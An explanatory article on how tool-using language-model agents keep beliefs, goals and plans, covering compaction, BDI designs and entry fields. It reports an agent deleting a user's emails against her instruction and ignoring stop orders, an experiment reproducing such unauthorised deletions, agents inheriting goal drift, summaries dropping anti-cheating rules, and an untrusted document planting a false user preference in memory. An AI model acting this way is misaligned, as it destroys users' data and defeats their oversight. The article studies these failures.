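# Inspectable belief and plan stores for tool-using language-model agents

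## What is a belief and plan store?

A belief and plan store is a record of an AI agent's current beliefs, goals and planned actions. It is kept outside the AI model, in a file or database that people and ordinary programs can read. An agent is a language model (a program that reads text and produces more text) that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result and chooses the next action. A belief is a statement that the system records as true or probable, such as that a certain valve is closed, and the word implies nothing about consciousness.

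The usual agent design has no belief and plan store. The agent's beliefs about the world, its goals and its plan exist only as text that the model rereads at every step.

### One cycle of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, first builds the model's input from general instructions, a list of available tools, rules on file and network access, the current folder and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call. Here it outputs a tool call with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the input, and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message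 to the user.

Codex resends everything because it treats each request as independent of the last. The model can take its first four actions into account when choosing the fifth only because the request includes their text. So most of the agent's state, meaning whatever its later steps depend on, is in the transcript, the chronological text of messages, tool calls and results. The user can't read all of the transcript, because Codex stores the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted body that OpenAI's servers can decode.

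The model also has internal state while it runs. As it processes the text, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, that contain whatever it has inferred about the situation. These are temporary, though providers save some of this computation between calls to cut costs. The saved part can be reused only when the new input begins with exactly the same text, so it adds no information that the text lacks.

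The outside world holds state too. After the agent edits the README, the edit is on disk and the agent can reread it. But the disk doesn't record the agent's intentions, so nobody can tell from a half-edited file what the agent was going to do to the other half.

The remaining place is a store, and Codex has a small part of one. Its built-in "update_plan" tool takes a plan and an optional explanation, so the harness receives the plan as structured data that a program can parse. Bolin's example includes no equivalent tool for beliefs.

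*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can't serve as a belief and plan store, even though they encode a great deal about the world. The expert systems of the 1980s kept their knowledge in an explicit database with two operations: "Tell" added a fact, and "Ask" drew a conclusion from the facts. A language model has something like Ask but no proper Tell. If a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the claim for the rest of that conversation, but the next user's conversation starts without it. Changing the weights means retraining, which is slow and expensive and alters much else. A store outside the model restores a form of Tell. A person or program changes one entry, and every later step can work from the new version, provided the harness puts it into the model's input.

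### Context windows and compaction

A transcript can't grow forever, because each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (small units of text) it can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, enough to exhaust the window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, describes a research agent that reads eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. The articles alone total nearly 329,000 tokens. Models also recall material less accurately as the window fills, an effect developers call context rot, so problems can start well before the limit.

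The standard remedy is compaction. Once the transcript passes a set length (150,000 tokens by default in Anthropic's version), the system replaces it with a summary, from which the agent continues. This is, in He's words, "lossy by design", because a detail whose importance shows only later may already be gone. Later rounds also summarise the earlier summaries. A lighter variant, which He treats separately as tool-result clearing, replaces only old tool results with a placeholder, on the assumption that the agent can fetch the data again if it needs to.

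A summary of this kind might look like a belief store. In early versions of Codex it was at least readable, because the model wrote it in plain text and started its next steps from it. OpenAI has since moved this job to its servers, and their output includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". This may well suit the model better than prose, but after compaction the user cannot read or correct part of the information the agent works from.

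### Transcript, action log, memory and store

Discussions of agents often confuse several kinds of record. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, similarly found that researchers use "long-context" (how much text a model can read at once) and "long-term memory" (whether information lasts from one step or session to another) almost interchangeably. But a system with a huge context window can still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

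A hypothetical example shows how the records differ. An agent is moving a company's website to a new server. Early on, it reads a settings file and finds that the database uses port 5432. An hour later, the user writes that the port is now 6432, and the agent edits the file.

The transcript contains both port numbers, along with everything the user, the model and the tools produced in between. To find the right port, a reader has to read as far as the correction and then trust that no further correction follows.

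An action log contains two lines for this episode, one for reading the file and one for editing it, each with a time and a result. It is a shorter and more reliable history of events than the transcript, but it doesn't record what the agent still has to do or why.

A retrieval memory holds notes that might be useful later, and a search returns those that seem to fit the current situation. Generative Agents, an influential design, ranks notes by recency, importance and relevance. The ranking does not depend on whether a note is still true, so a search for the database port could return the old number, the new one or both.

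A belief and plan store records the system's current beliefs, goals and intentions. For example, it has one current entry for the port, 6432, along with a goal (the site runs on the new server) and the next step of the plan (test the database connection). The entry's history may still include the old port number, but it is no longer a belief.

One file can play more than one of these roles. For example, He's research agent can write notes that outlast a session, such as the finding that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, with a lifespan of four to six months. The file is a retrieval memory if the agent looks up notes only when they seem relevant. It works as a belief store if the harness shows the model the current notes at each step and something corrects them when they go out of date.

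### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The idea is much older than language models. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, traces it to a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman and to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), software from the same year.

Bratman argued that intentions play their own part in how people decide what to do and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone may want to go to a concert tonight and also want to finish a tax return, and believe that either is possible. Those beliefs and desires don't determine which she will do. Once she intends to go to the concert, she stops weighing the two, works out how to get there and turns down a dinner invitation that would clash. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) gives the version that computer scientists adopted, in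 which an agent's desires may contradict one another but the intentions it adopts from among them must be consistent.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, made this an engineering argument. Their main example was a system for sequencing arriving aircraft, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Such a system gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some places and times. No single reading covers the whole wind field, so the system needs a component that accumulates the information, which they call its beliefs. It also needs information about its objectives, which may not all be achievable together. These objectives are its desires.

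The case for intentions takes longer. Classical decision theory would have the system work out the best landing order afresh whenever the wind changes, but the calculation takes time, and the wind may change again before it ends. A conventional program would do the opposite and carry out its first answer to the end regardless. A course between the two is possible only if the system keeps a record of what it has chosen, so that it can stick to the choice and reconsider when something significant happens. That record is the intention. (How readily a system should give one up is a design question in its own right.)

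Rao and Georgeff's basic interpreter keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in three separate data structures, plus a queue of events, and repeats the following steps:

1. Read the queue and list the options that the new events open up.
2. Deliberate, and select some of those options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. Carry out an action, if an intention calls for one now.
5. Collect whatever has happened outside in the meantime.
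6. Drop the desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

PRS had already put much of this into practice. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how it controlled a robot named Flakey in a space-station scenario. When asked to fetch a wrench, the robot plans a route and sets off. If it detects a warning light for a faulty jet on the way, it deals with the fault first. It can then resume the errand because the errand is still in its record of intentions.

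The entries were short. Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, applied PRS to faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, using a simulator. The belief that valve 1 is closed is written "(position v1 cl)". Adding an exclamation mark in front turns the expression into the goal of closing the valve, and adding a question mark instead turns it into a test of whether the valve is closed.

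In one scenario, PRS receives a request to close a valve and asks the astronaut to move the switch. The valve takes about two seconds to move. During that time its indicator doesn't match the switch, and it passes through a striped "barberpole" reading that can also signal a fault. PRS now has three open intentions: to answer the request, to check the mismatch and to check the striped reading. The last waits until the indicator matches the switch or ten seconds pass. The intentions have names such as "Open or Close Valve" and "Switch Dilemma (Barberpole)", so a person looking at the list at that moment could see what PRS was waiting for.

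None of this strictly requires separate data structures. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that a designer can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions and then build it some other way. They kept the structures explicit because they expected this to help the system communicate with people or other programs and to make it simpler to build, maintain and verify. Their evidence was practical experience. After developers of an air-combat simulator replaced rules written in FORTRAN with explicit plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. That figure comes from the system's own builders and concerns the work of programmers more than the quality of the system's decisions.

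The scheme carries over to language-model agents, but with a major difference in how entries affect actions. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, matches beliefs to the agent's world state and memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and pending tool calls. In PRS, the interpreter matched entries to procedures mechanically, so a new belief could directly trigger a new course of action. A language model processes an entry as more text, and its next action is not guaranteed to follow from it. To address this, Nowaczyk has the model only propose beliefs and plans, while the surrounding software adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules. He argues for this on engineering grounds and does not test it experimentally.

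### The belief state

A second approach comes from the mathematics of decisions under partial observation, where a decision-maker has to act on incomplete information. Suppose Flakey's wrench is in one of three lockers and the robot has no idea which. Its belief state is a probability for each possible situation, here one third for each locker. The robot opens the first locker, finds it empty, and the probabilities become zero, one half and one half.

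If the probabilities are exact, the decision-maker can discard the whole history of what it saw and did and still choose as well as if it had kept it. The rule for updating the probabilities exactly is called the Bayes filter. Ideally, a belief store would likewise be a short record that makes the transcript unnecessary for choosing the next action.

Real systems fall short of this ideal because nobody can list every possible state of a large software project, let alone give each a probability. Rao and Georgeff ran into the same limit. They began with decision trees that attach probabilities to chance events, then reduced each probability to either believed or not believed. Their working system went further and stored only simple facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements, so it could not record that the wrench is in locker two or locker three.

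### Inspectable and auditable

A store is inspectable if a person can both find an entry and understand it. The item that Codex carries forward after compaction is easy to find but impossible to understand because it is encrypted. Each sentence in a 300,000-token transcript may be clear, but the relevant one is hard to find.

Structured entries can also fail, for example when their names don't show what they contain. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, built a language-model agent with explicit beliefs, desires, an intention and a library of plans. One of their test questions is how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon. In their printed example, the agent stores the distance and his speed as separate beliefs, each with a unit and a source, but both are named "target_entity". The designers wanted general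 names so that the agent could reuse its plans on other questions, but "distance" and "speed" would probably have been clearer to a person checking the record.

In an auditable store, one can also establish when an entry changed, why, and who or what changed it. A text file that the agent overwrites whenever it learns something is inspectable but not auditable, because the earlier version and the reason for replacing it are lost. An audit needs dated versions, the identity of each writer, and provenance, which is a record of where an entry came from, such as a tool result, a user or an inference.

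Nowaczyk's running example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. An overheating alert arrives, the model suggests that fast charging in hot weather caused it, a simulation estimates that the risk exceeds the limit, and the system reduces the vehicle's power. Each step is recorded in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. If the operator later asks why the vehicle was slow that day, an investigator can trace the power reduction back through the simulation and the suggested cause to the original alert. The log alone cannot establish that the suggested cause was right, or that the model had no other grounds for suggesting it.

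Advocates of explicit stores make two claims for them. The first is that stores make agents work better, because the agent loses track less often, contradicts itself less and finishes more of what it starts. A fair test compares the same model on the same tasks with and without a store. In early results from Lawton and colleagues, an agent built around a small model correctly answered five of 53 questions (9.4%) from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, whether or not it started with a library of plans from earlier runs. It reached seven (13.2%) when it had several rounds at each question and a correct answer in any round counted. All of these figures come from variants of one architecture, so they don't show how the model would have done with no store at all.

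The second claim is that stores make agents easier to oversee, because a person can see what the agent takes to be true and what it is about to do, and can step in before it acts. Either claim could be true without the other. Lawton and colleagues read their agent's traces and judged that the ready-made plans had improved the structure of its reasoning, although the number of correct answers stayed the same. Better structure helps oversight only if the store's entries are accurate and the agent acts on them.

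## What happens when an agent's state exists only in its context window?

Without a store, an agent can get something wrong that it has already read, through removal, neglect or contradiction. In the website move example, the user writes that the database port has changed from 5432 to 6432. Compaction may remove that message, leaving the new number out of the model's input. The message may remain but have no effect on the next action, because it is one line among 200,000 tokens. Or the model may use 5432, because the old settings file is also in the transcript and nothing marks it as out of date.

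Distinguishing these problems matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. A larger context window postpones compaction, but the extra text gives the model more to overlook and more old statements to confuse with current ones. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study of what compaction does to safety rules, distinguishes rules that have been deleted from rules that are present but overlooked. It cites Gamage (2026), who found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows and attributed this to the model's attention being spread over more text. *Governance Decay* reports a similar decline but traces it to compaction, which deletes the prohibition.

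### Instructions that compaction removed

The best-known case dates from early 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails. Screenshots described by the programmer Willison on his blog show her telling it to stop several times within three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She stopped it by running to the computer and killing the processes.

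Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible but rests on her own account, so the AI Incident Database words its entry, *Incident 1542*, as something she reported. The scale also grew in the retelling. Fortune (2026) quotes a conference speaker who said that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. In its own message, reproduced in the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails.

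Compaction probably wasn't the only cause. Her orders to stop came after the deletions had begun, so the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain why the agent ignored them. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told another user that she had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A leftover one would have contradicted her instructions. When she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered being told to wait, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply is weak evidence that it remembered, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

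The agent then wrote the rule into a file named MEMORY.md. The Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the file's contents survive compaction, whereas an instruction in the chat may not.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the episode into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. Once the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a short message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

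The summary retained the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among the 75 without the instruction, a rate of 37%. The other two were among the 25 that still had it, a rate of 8%. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. So removal explains much of the damage but not all of it, since in those 13 sessions the agent had the instruction in a recent message and deleted emails anyway. (The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so they are not 100 independent trials.)

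In the same study, Wang and colleagues also tested 15 "side constraints", instructions that limit how an agent does a task without changing its goal. They inserted these into long histories of chat, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries retained 17% of them. For one set of agent transcripts, retention was around 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and it declined as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so each had to cover up to ten times as much text. When a separate step extracted the constraints into a list, in effect a small store for the user's rules, and appended it to the summary, retention rose above 90% in all three settings.

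Stronger models have the same problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined runs on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task prompt sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap the old one inside it. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real users' coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

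Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. An agent can reread its code to see what it is building and how far it has got, but the rules exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't look them up once a summary omits them.

### Does a plan survive outside the text?

An agent usually writes its plan early, so the plan is among the first text removed when the context window fills up. Losing that text wouldn't matter much if the model also carried the plan forward in some internal form. In *Plans Don't Persist*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for such a form with a method they call replay pairing.

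Their main agent ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. At the second step, a message asked the agent for its complete plan. Mehta and Datta recorded the rest of the run with the plan in the history (condition A). They then fed the model the same actions and observations again, minus the request for a plan and the reply (condition B). At every step they extracted the model's hidden state, here a list of 8,192 numbers computed at the last token of the input, and measured how far apart the two conditions were:

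$$\text{plan signal} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{h}_B) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}_A \cdot \mathbf{h}_B}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_A \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{h}_B \rVert}$$

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The signal is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Before the plan, the two inputs are identical, so the signal is practically zero. At the first action after the plan, it averaged 0.453 over 80 tasks, equivalent to an angle of about 57 degrees. It fell to 0.110, or about 27 degrees, at the second action and to 0.027 by the fifth. On 30 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, it fell even faster, from 0.445 to 0.036.

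Mehta and Datta concluded that ordinary language-model agents don't carry a plan forward as lasting internal state and have to reread it.

A low signal means only that the plan's presence made little difference to one hidden state at one moment. It doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, which is still in the input at every step of condition A, so the model can use it whenever it is relevant to the next action. Condition B also contains information about the plan, because it replays actions that the agent chose with the plan in view. If the agent has just carried a potato to the microwave, the history reveals much of what it intended. From the second action onwards, B contains at least one such clue, which could shrink the signal even if the model relied on the plan throughout.

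The comparison has other weaknesses, which Mehta and Datta acknowledge. Besides the plan, the two histories differ in length, the position of later text and the form of the conversation. The first high value may partly reflect that the model in A has just answered an unusual request. Replacing the plan with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these effects, but they left that for future work. They also ran each task only once in this part of the study.

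The signal's rapid fade on Llama shouldn't be taken as a general fact about language models. In 15 paired runs with Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, the signal rose from 0.030 at the second action to about 0.13 by the nineteenth. On five tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes out its reasoning before each action, gave a signal of only 0.022 at the first action. Its earlier reasoning had repeated parts of the plan, so condition B still contained them. Removing that reasoning from B raised the signal to 0.058.

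A second experiment measured what agents did when text disappeared. Mehta and Datta ran 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four conditions, again with Llama-3.1-70B. In the fourth, a detector trained on hidden states controlled when the plan went back into the input, which happened about six times per run.

| What the model could read | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
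| System prompt and last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan always included | 20.7% |
| The same, with the plan as an occasional reminder | 24.7% |

Removing old text clearly did harm, but the missing plan can't have been the main reason, because putting it back made no detectable difference. Mehta and Datta think the agent mostly needed the discarded observations and actions. That seems right, because a plan from the second step can include finding a mug but can't list the cupboards the agent later found empty. A store would therefore probably need up-to-date beliefs alongside the plan. But the experiment didn't test that combination, and four messages is a very tight limit.

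### Repeated searches

Some agents repeatedly search for something they have already found. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, counted how often this happens in four existing agent designs, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each pair of successive searches, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two. They counted a run as stuck if the result exceeded one half for at least two pairs in a row.

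On MuSiQue, a set of 500 questions that require linking several facts from Wikipedia, between 115 and 173 runs got stuck, depending on the design. One question asks for the mother of the screenwriter of *WarGames*. In the second round, the agent retrieved the answer in a passage describing him as the son of the actress Jane Greer. By rounds eight to ten, its reasoning still discussed the screenwriters but no longer mentioned their mothers, and its final answer was wrong. The trace alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the passage or no longer had it, since designs of this kind drop the oldest text when the input gets too long.

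Kausik and colleagues found that agents also drifted away from the question in 236 of the 500 MuSiQue runs with ReAct, a standard design that adds each thought, action and result to a growing transcript. One question mentioned the Somali Ajuran Empire only as a clue to another people's identity, but the agent was still searching for the empire's history in its fifth round.

To measure how much the transcript helped, Kausik and colleagues erased it after every step, so the model saw only the question and the latest result. They then repeated the runs with a short belief record in place of the transcript. A separate model call updated the record after each search with new facts and open questions, and periodically trimmed it to about six items. On MuSiQue, ReAct scored 29.6% with its transcript, 12.2% with no history and 36.8% with a record in ordinary prose. IRCoT, which alternates sentences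 of reasoning with searches, scored 14.4%, 9.0% and 25.9% in the same three conditions.

So the transcripts contained useful information, but a much shorter record was more useful. On questions about software projects, IRCoT did better with no history (31.7%) than with its transcript (27.3%). It also got stuck in 197 of its 260 runs on these questions, which suggests that its old text was reinforcing the loop.

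The benefit of the record varied. The record usually worked better as prose than as structured data. MemGPT, which already lets the model edit a block of memory, gained nothing from either version on the software questions. The loop counts come from runs with ordinary transcripts, so it is unclear from the scores whether the record reduced looping or helped in some other way. All the agents used the same small model, so the size of the gain may differ for larger models.

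A simple software check detected stalled searches better than the model did. Kausik and colleagues' check forced an answer when searches kept repeating and returned little new text. For IRCoT on the software questions, this cut token use by 39% and raised accuracy. They also tried asking GPT-4o-mini whether its search had stalled. With a cautious prompt, the search used 159% more tokens than with no check. With a neutral prompt, it stopped too early and accuracy fell by five points.

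### Old text that competes with new

Context rot, the loss of accuracy as the window fills, can occur even when all of the input is current. Salle and colleagues cite earlier findings that models make too little use of information in the middle of a long input. Outdated statements cause a separate problem. *Unable to Forget* (2025), a workshop paper cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes a limit "beyond context length" and attributes it to proactive interference, psychologists' term for older memories getting in the way of newer ones. On this account, an agent that has read five successive values for a port number could pick an outdated one even in a fairly short transcript.

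The conflict is also harder to find in a long text. Kausik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models detected contradictions much better between two statements side by side than across a whole document. This favours comparing each new fact with the few relevant entries in a store, provided that the right entries are retrieved.

An agent's past behaviour can compete with its instructions in a similar way. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied how agents under pressure move away from an assigned goal over long contexts in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studied the same question with newer models, using a stock-trading simulation in which the agent had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. These models largely kept to the goal under pressure. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent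 that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of returning to the goal.

This matters in practice when one model takes over a half-finished job from another. Some agents periodically rewrite a to-do list to keep the goal near the end of the input. But rewriting the list doesn't remove the bad example if the earlier transcript is still there.

### The case for keeping the transcript

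A complete transcript still contains details whose importance becomes clear only later, and no shorter record can guarantee that. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a simple version of this. Suppose the history consists of N independent blocks of k random bits each, and the model's input has room for only B bits. After the agent has compressed the history, someone picks a block at random and asks for it exactly. If the agent can't go back to the original, then

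$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits each and room for only 10,000 bits, the agent succeeds at most about 10% of the time. Real transcripts are repetitive and partly predictable, so a good summary can do better. But the argument also applies to a belief store, so a store that completely replaces the transcript will sometimes lack what the agent needs.

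Xu and colleagues' system, VISTA, lets the agent move long pieces of text from its input into files, leaving a short label and summary in their place, and read the exact text back later. It also continuously shows the model how much space each piece takes up and how much is left. VISTA completed 38 of the 75 long tasks in LOCA-Bench, compared with 32 for Anthropic's Claude Code and 17 for ReAct.

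Saving the history isn't enough by itself. Salle and colleagues tried writing the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where the file was. On PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, this barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

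Newer models also seem to cope better with both long inputs and frequent compaction. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and at most about two at the highest. Yet scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. The PaperBench figures cover only three papers with two runs per setting, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on the newer models.

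The choice of tasks also favours compaction, as Salle and colleagues themselves argue. The goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the work stays on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary left out. The project files therefore partly serve as a store. But they don't contain the user's rules, and a benchmark score may not reflect the loss of those rules. On ProgramBench, scores stayed roughly level however often compaction occurred, even though the summaries dropped more and more of the rules against cheating.

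## What should an entry for a belief, a goal or a plan contain?

An entry needs enough fields for a person or program to tell what belief, goal or plan it records, where it came from, when it holds and what depends on it.

A hypothetical agent is moving a shop's order database to a new server. The operator's rule is that the agent may wipe the old server after a successful nightly backup. At 02:00 on Tuesday the backup tool reports success. The agent reads the report at 09:00 and stores the result as a belief, B1. It concludes that it may wipe the old server, stores that as a second belief, B2, and adds the wipe to its plan as step P1.

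| Field | B1 | B2 | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Observation | Inference | Plan step |
| Content | The nightly backup succeeded | The agent may wipe the old server | Wipe the old server |
| Source | Backup tool | Model | Model |
| Time it applies to | 02:00 | From 02:00 until B1 or the rule changes | After the orders are on the new server |
| Time recorded | 09:00 | 09:01 | 09:02 |
| Confidence | High | High | None |
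| Depends on | The tool's report | B1 and the operator's rule | B2 (precondition); copying the orders (earlier step) |
| Expected effect | None | None | The old server holds no order data |
| Status | Confirmed | Confirmed | Waiting |

### The fields of a belief

An entry must state a belief narrowly enough for new evidence to confirm or contradict it. "The backup is fine" could mean that the backup ran, that it finished, or that someone has restored data from it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a system with a stricter format, Nous, in which each belief covers one attribute of one thing and gives a probability for every value on a fixed list. For example, a belief about a person's employer might give probabilities of 0.87 for Sarvam AI, 0.08 for Google and 0.05 for unknown. A program can then tell immediately which belief new evidence concerns, but someone has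 to supply the list of values.

Provenance is more reliable when the harness records it, because an agent that labels its own sources could label a guess as a tool result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes links that the harness logs, links that a model or person infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. In the example, the harness can log that the backup tool ran and what it printed, but whether that output supports B1 is a judgement. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) has the software fill in the source according to the route a claim took (the model's weights, a document store, a derivation rule or the user), rather than having a classifier infer it from the finished claim.

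A source field that goes back only one step can also mislead. Suppose a status page and a daily email both copy the backup tool's report. An agent that reads both might count them as two confirmations of B1. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call this false corroboration. They trace two entries, u and v, back through everything they depend on to their sets of original sources, R_u and R_v. The entries count as independent only if

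$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \quad R_v \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

Each of the two entries must have at least one accepted original source, and they must not share any. The status page and the email share one, so together they add nothing to the tool's report.

A belief needs at least two timestamps because an agent often learns of an event hours after it happened. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal agents, records three times: when the event occurred, the period for which the statement holds, and when the system took it in. In the example, the backup covers orders up to 02:00. If the shop takes orders overnight, the backup lacks any that arrived later, and an entry stamped only "09:00" would not show that gap.

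The distinction also matters when someone investigates a mistake. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026), which concerns medical records, defines a belief by the time it is about, t, and the time of the system's knowledge, τ:

$$b_\tau(x_t) = P(x_t \mid \text{everything the system was aware of by } \tau)$$

Suppose an agent wipes a server at 09:30 and discovers at noon that the 02:00 backup was corrupt. To judge whether the wipe was reasonable, an investigator needs to know what the agent believed at 09:30 about the 02:00 backup. A store that keeps only the agent's latest belief about that backup won't contain this.

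The list of supporting entries connects a belief to its reasons. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) makes it one of only three parts of a belief, alongside the content and a timestamp. If B1 turns out to be false, a program can follow the links from it to find B2 and P1, which would otherwise still look sound.

An entry's status shows whether the agent can rely on it now. In *Time and Space*, a statement becomes confirmed once it has provenance and no unresolved conflict, and returns to tentative if either condition no longer holds. *WorldLines* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work over long periods, uses finer labels in its memory system: fresh, stale, uncertain and contradicted. If Bob tells the robot that the laptop is on the sofa, the system rates his report lower than it would rate the robot's own observation. If Bob later enters the room while the robot is elsewhere, the laptop's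 location becomes uncertain, even though nobody has reported that it moved. Similarly, B1 should no longer count as confirmed grounds for wiping the server once new orders arrive there.

Designers disagree about which entries should have a confidence score. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) gives a score between 0 and 1 to an agent's opinions but none to its summaries of facts. *Truth for Believable AI* scores claims and uses both the score and provenance to decide how firmly the agent may express them. Its comparison version ignores provenance and asserts any claim scored 0.75 or higher. That seems too permissive for an agent that can run a wipe command, because a model can assign high confidence to a claim it never checked.

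### Goals and plan steps

The entry for a goal should record who set the goal, what limits apply, and how to tell when the agent has achieved it. In the example, the operator's goal is for the shop to run on the new server, and the limit is that no order may be lost.

If a goal's entry doesn't record its author, the harness can't distinguish the operator's goal from one that the agent picked up from a web page. The limits on a goal need their own field because the agent can lose them and still keep the goal. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent still had the job of tidying the emails after compaction, but had often lost the instruction to wait.

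The completion test works best when a program can run it. Lawton and colleagues had their model write conditions such as "ground_belief(final_answer) is known". The harness checks whether the store has an entry called "final_answer", which uses no tokens and requires no judgement from the model. But it doesn't check the entry's contents. In one run of the question about Kipchoge running to the Moon, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of his marathon pace and answered 0.0003561723, when the expected answer was 17. An entry with that value would pass. For the database, a better test would compare the orders on the two servers and confirm that new orders reach the new server.

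Plan steps need preconditions and dependencies, which are easy to confuse. A precondition is a fact that must hold, such as B2. A dependency is an earlier step that must finish, such as copying the orders. If P1 listed only the dependency, it would run as soon as the copying finished, whatever had happened to the backup.

Lawton and colleagues' plan for the Kipchoge question shows how a harness can use these fields. Two steps fetch his pace and the distance, and they can run at the same time because they have no dependencies. A third divides one number by the other, a fourth rounds the result and a fifth gives the answer. Each step has an expected effect, usually that a named belief now exists, and the harness checks for that effect instead of trusting the agent's report of success. About 90% of these checks needed only a simple match on the name.

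The same reliance on names caused some runs to fail. In some, a step saved its result under an unexpected name, so the harness couldn't find the belief it was checking for, although the agent had reported success. In others, the mismatched name left every remaining step waiting for a result that was already in the store.

A status field matters most when an agent restarts. If P1 had no status, the plan wouldn't show whether the wipe had already happened. Repeating the wipe could destroy whatever someone had since put on the server.

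### Observations, inferences and instructions

B1 is less well supported than its label suggests, because the agent observed only that the backup tool printed a success message. It is a further inference that the backup is complete and usable. A carefully designed store would either record that inference separately or leave it to be checked by a restore test. *Generated Context versus Governed State* describes treating evidence as if it were belief as the most common confusion of this kind in systems built around language models.

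The confusion can grow as an agent rewrites its own notes. He and Yu describe an agent that reads an untrusted document containing the claim that the user prefers to share data publicly. A background process condenses the document into a user profile. In a later session, the agent retrieves the profile and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

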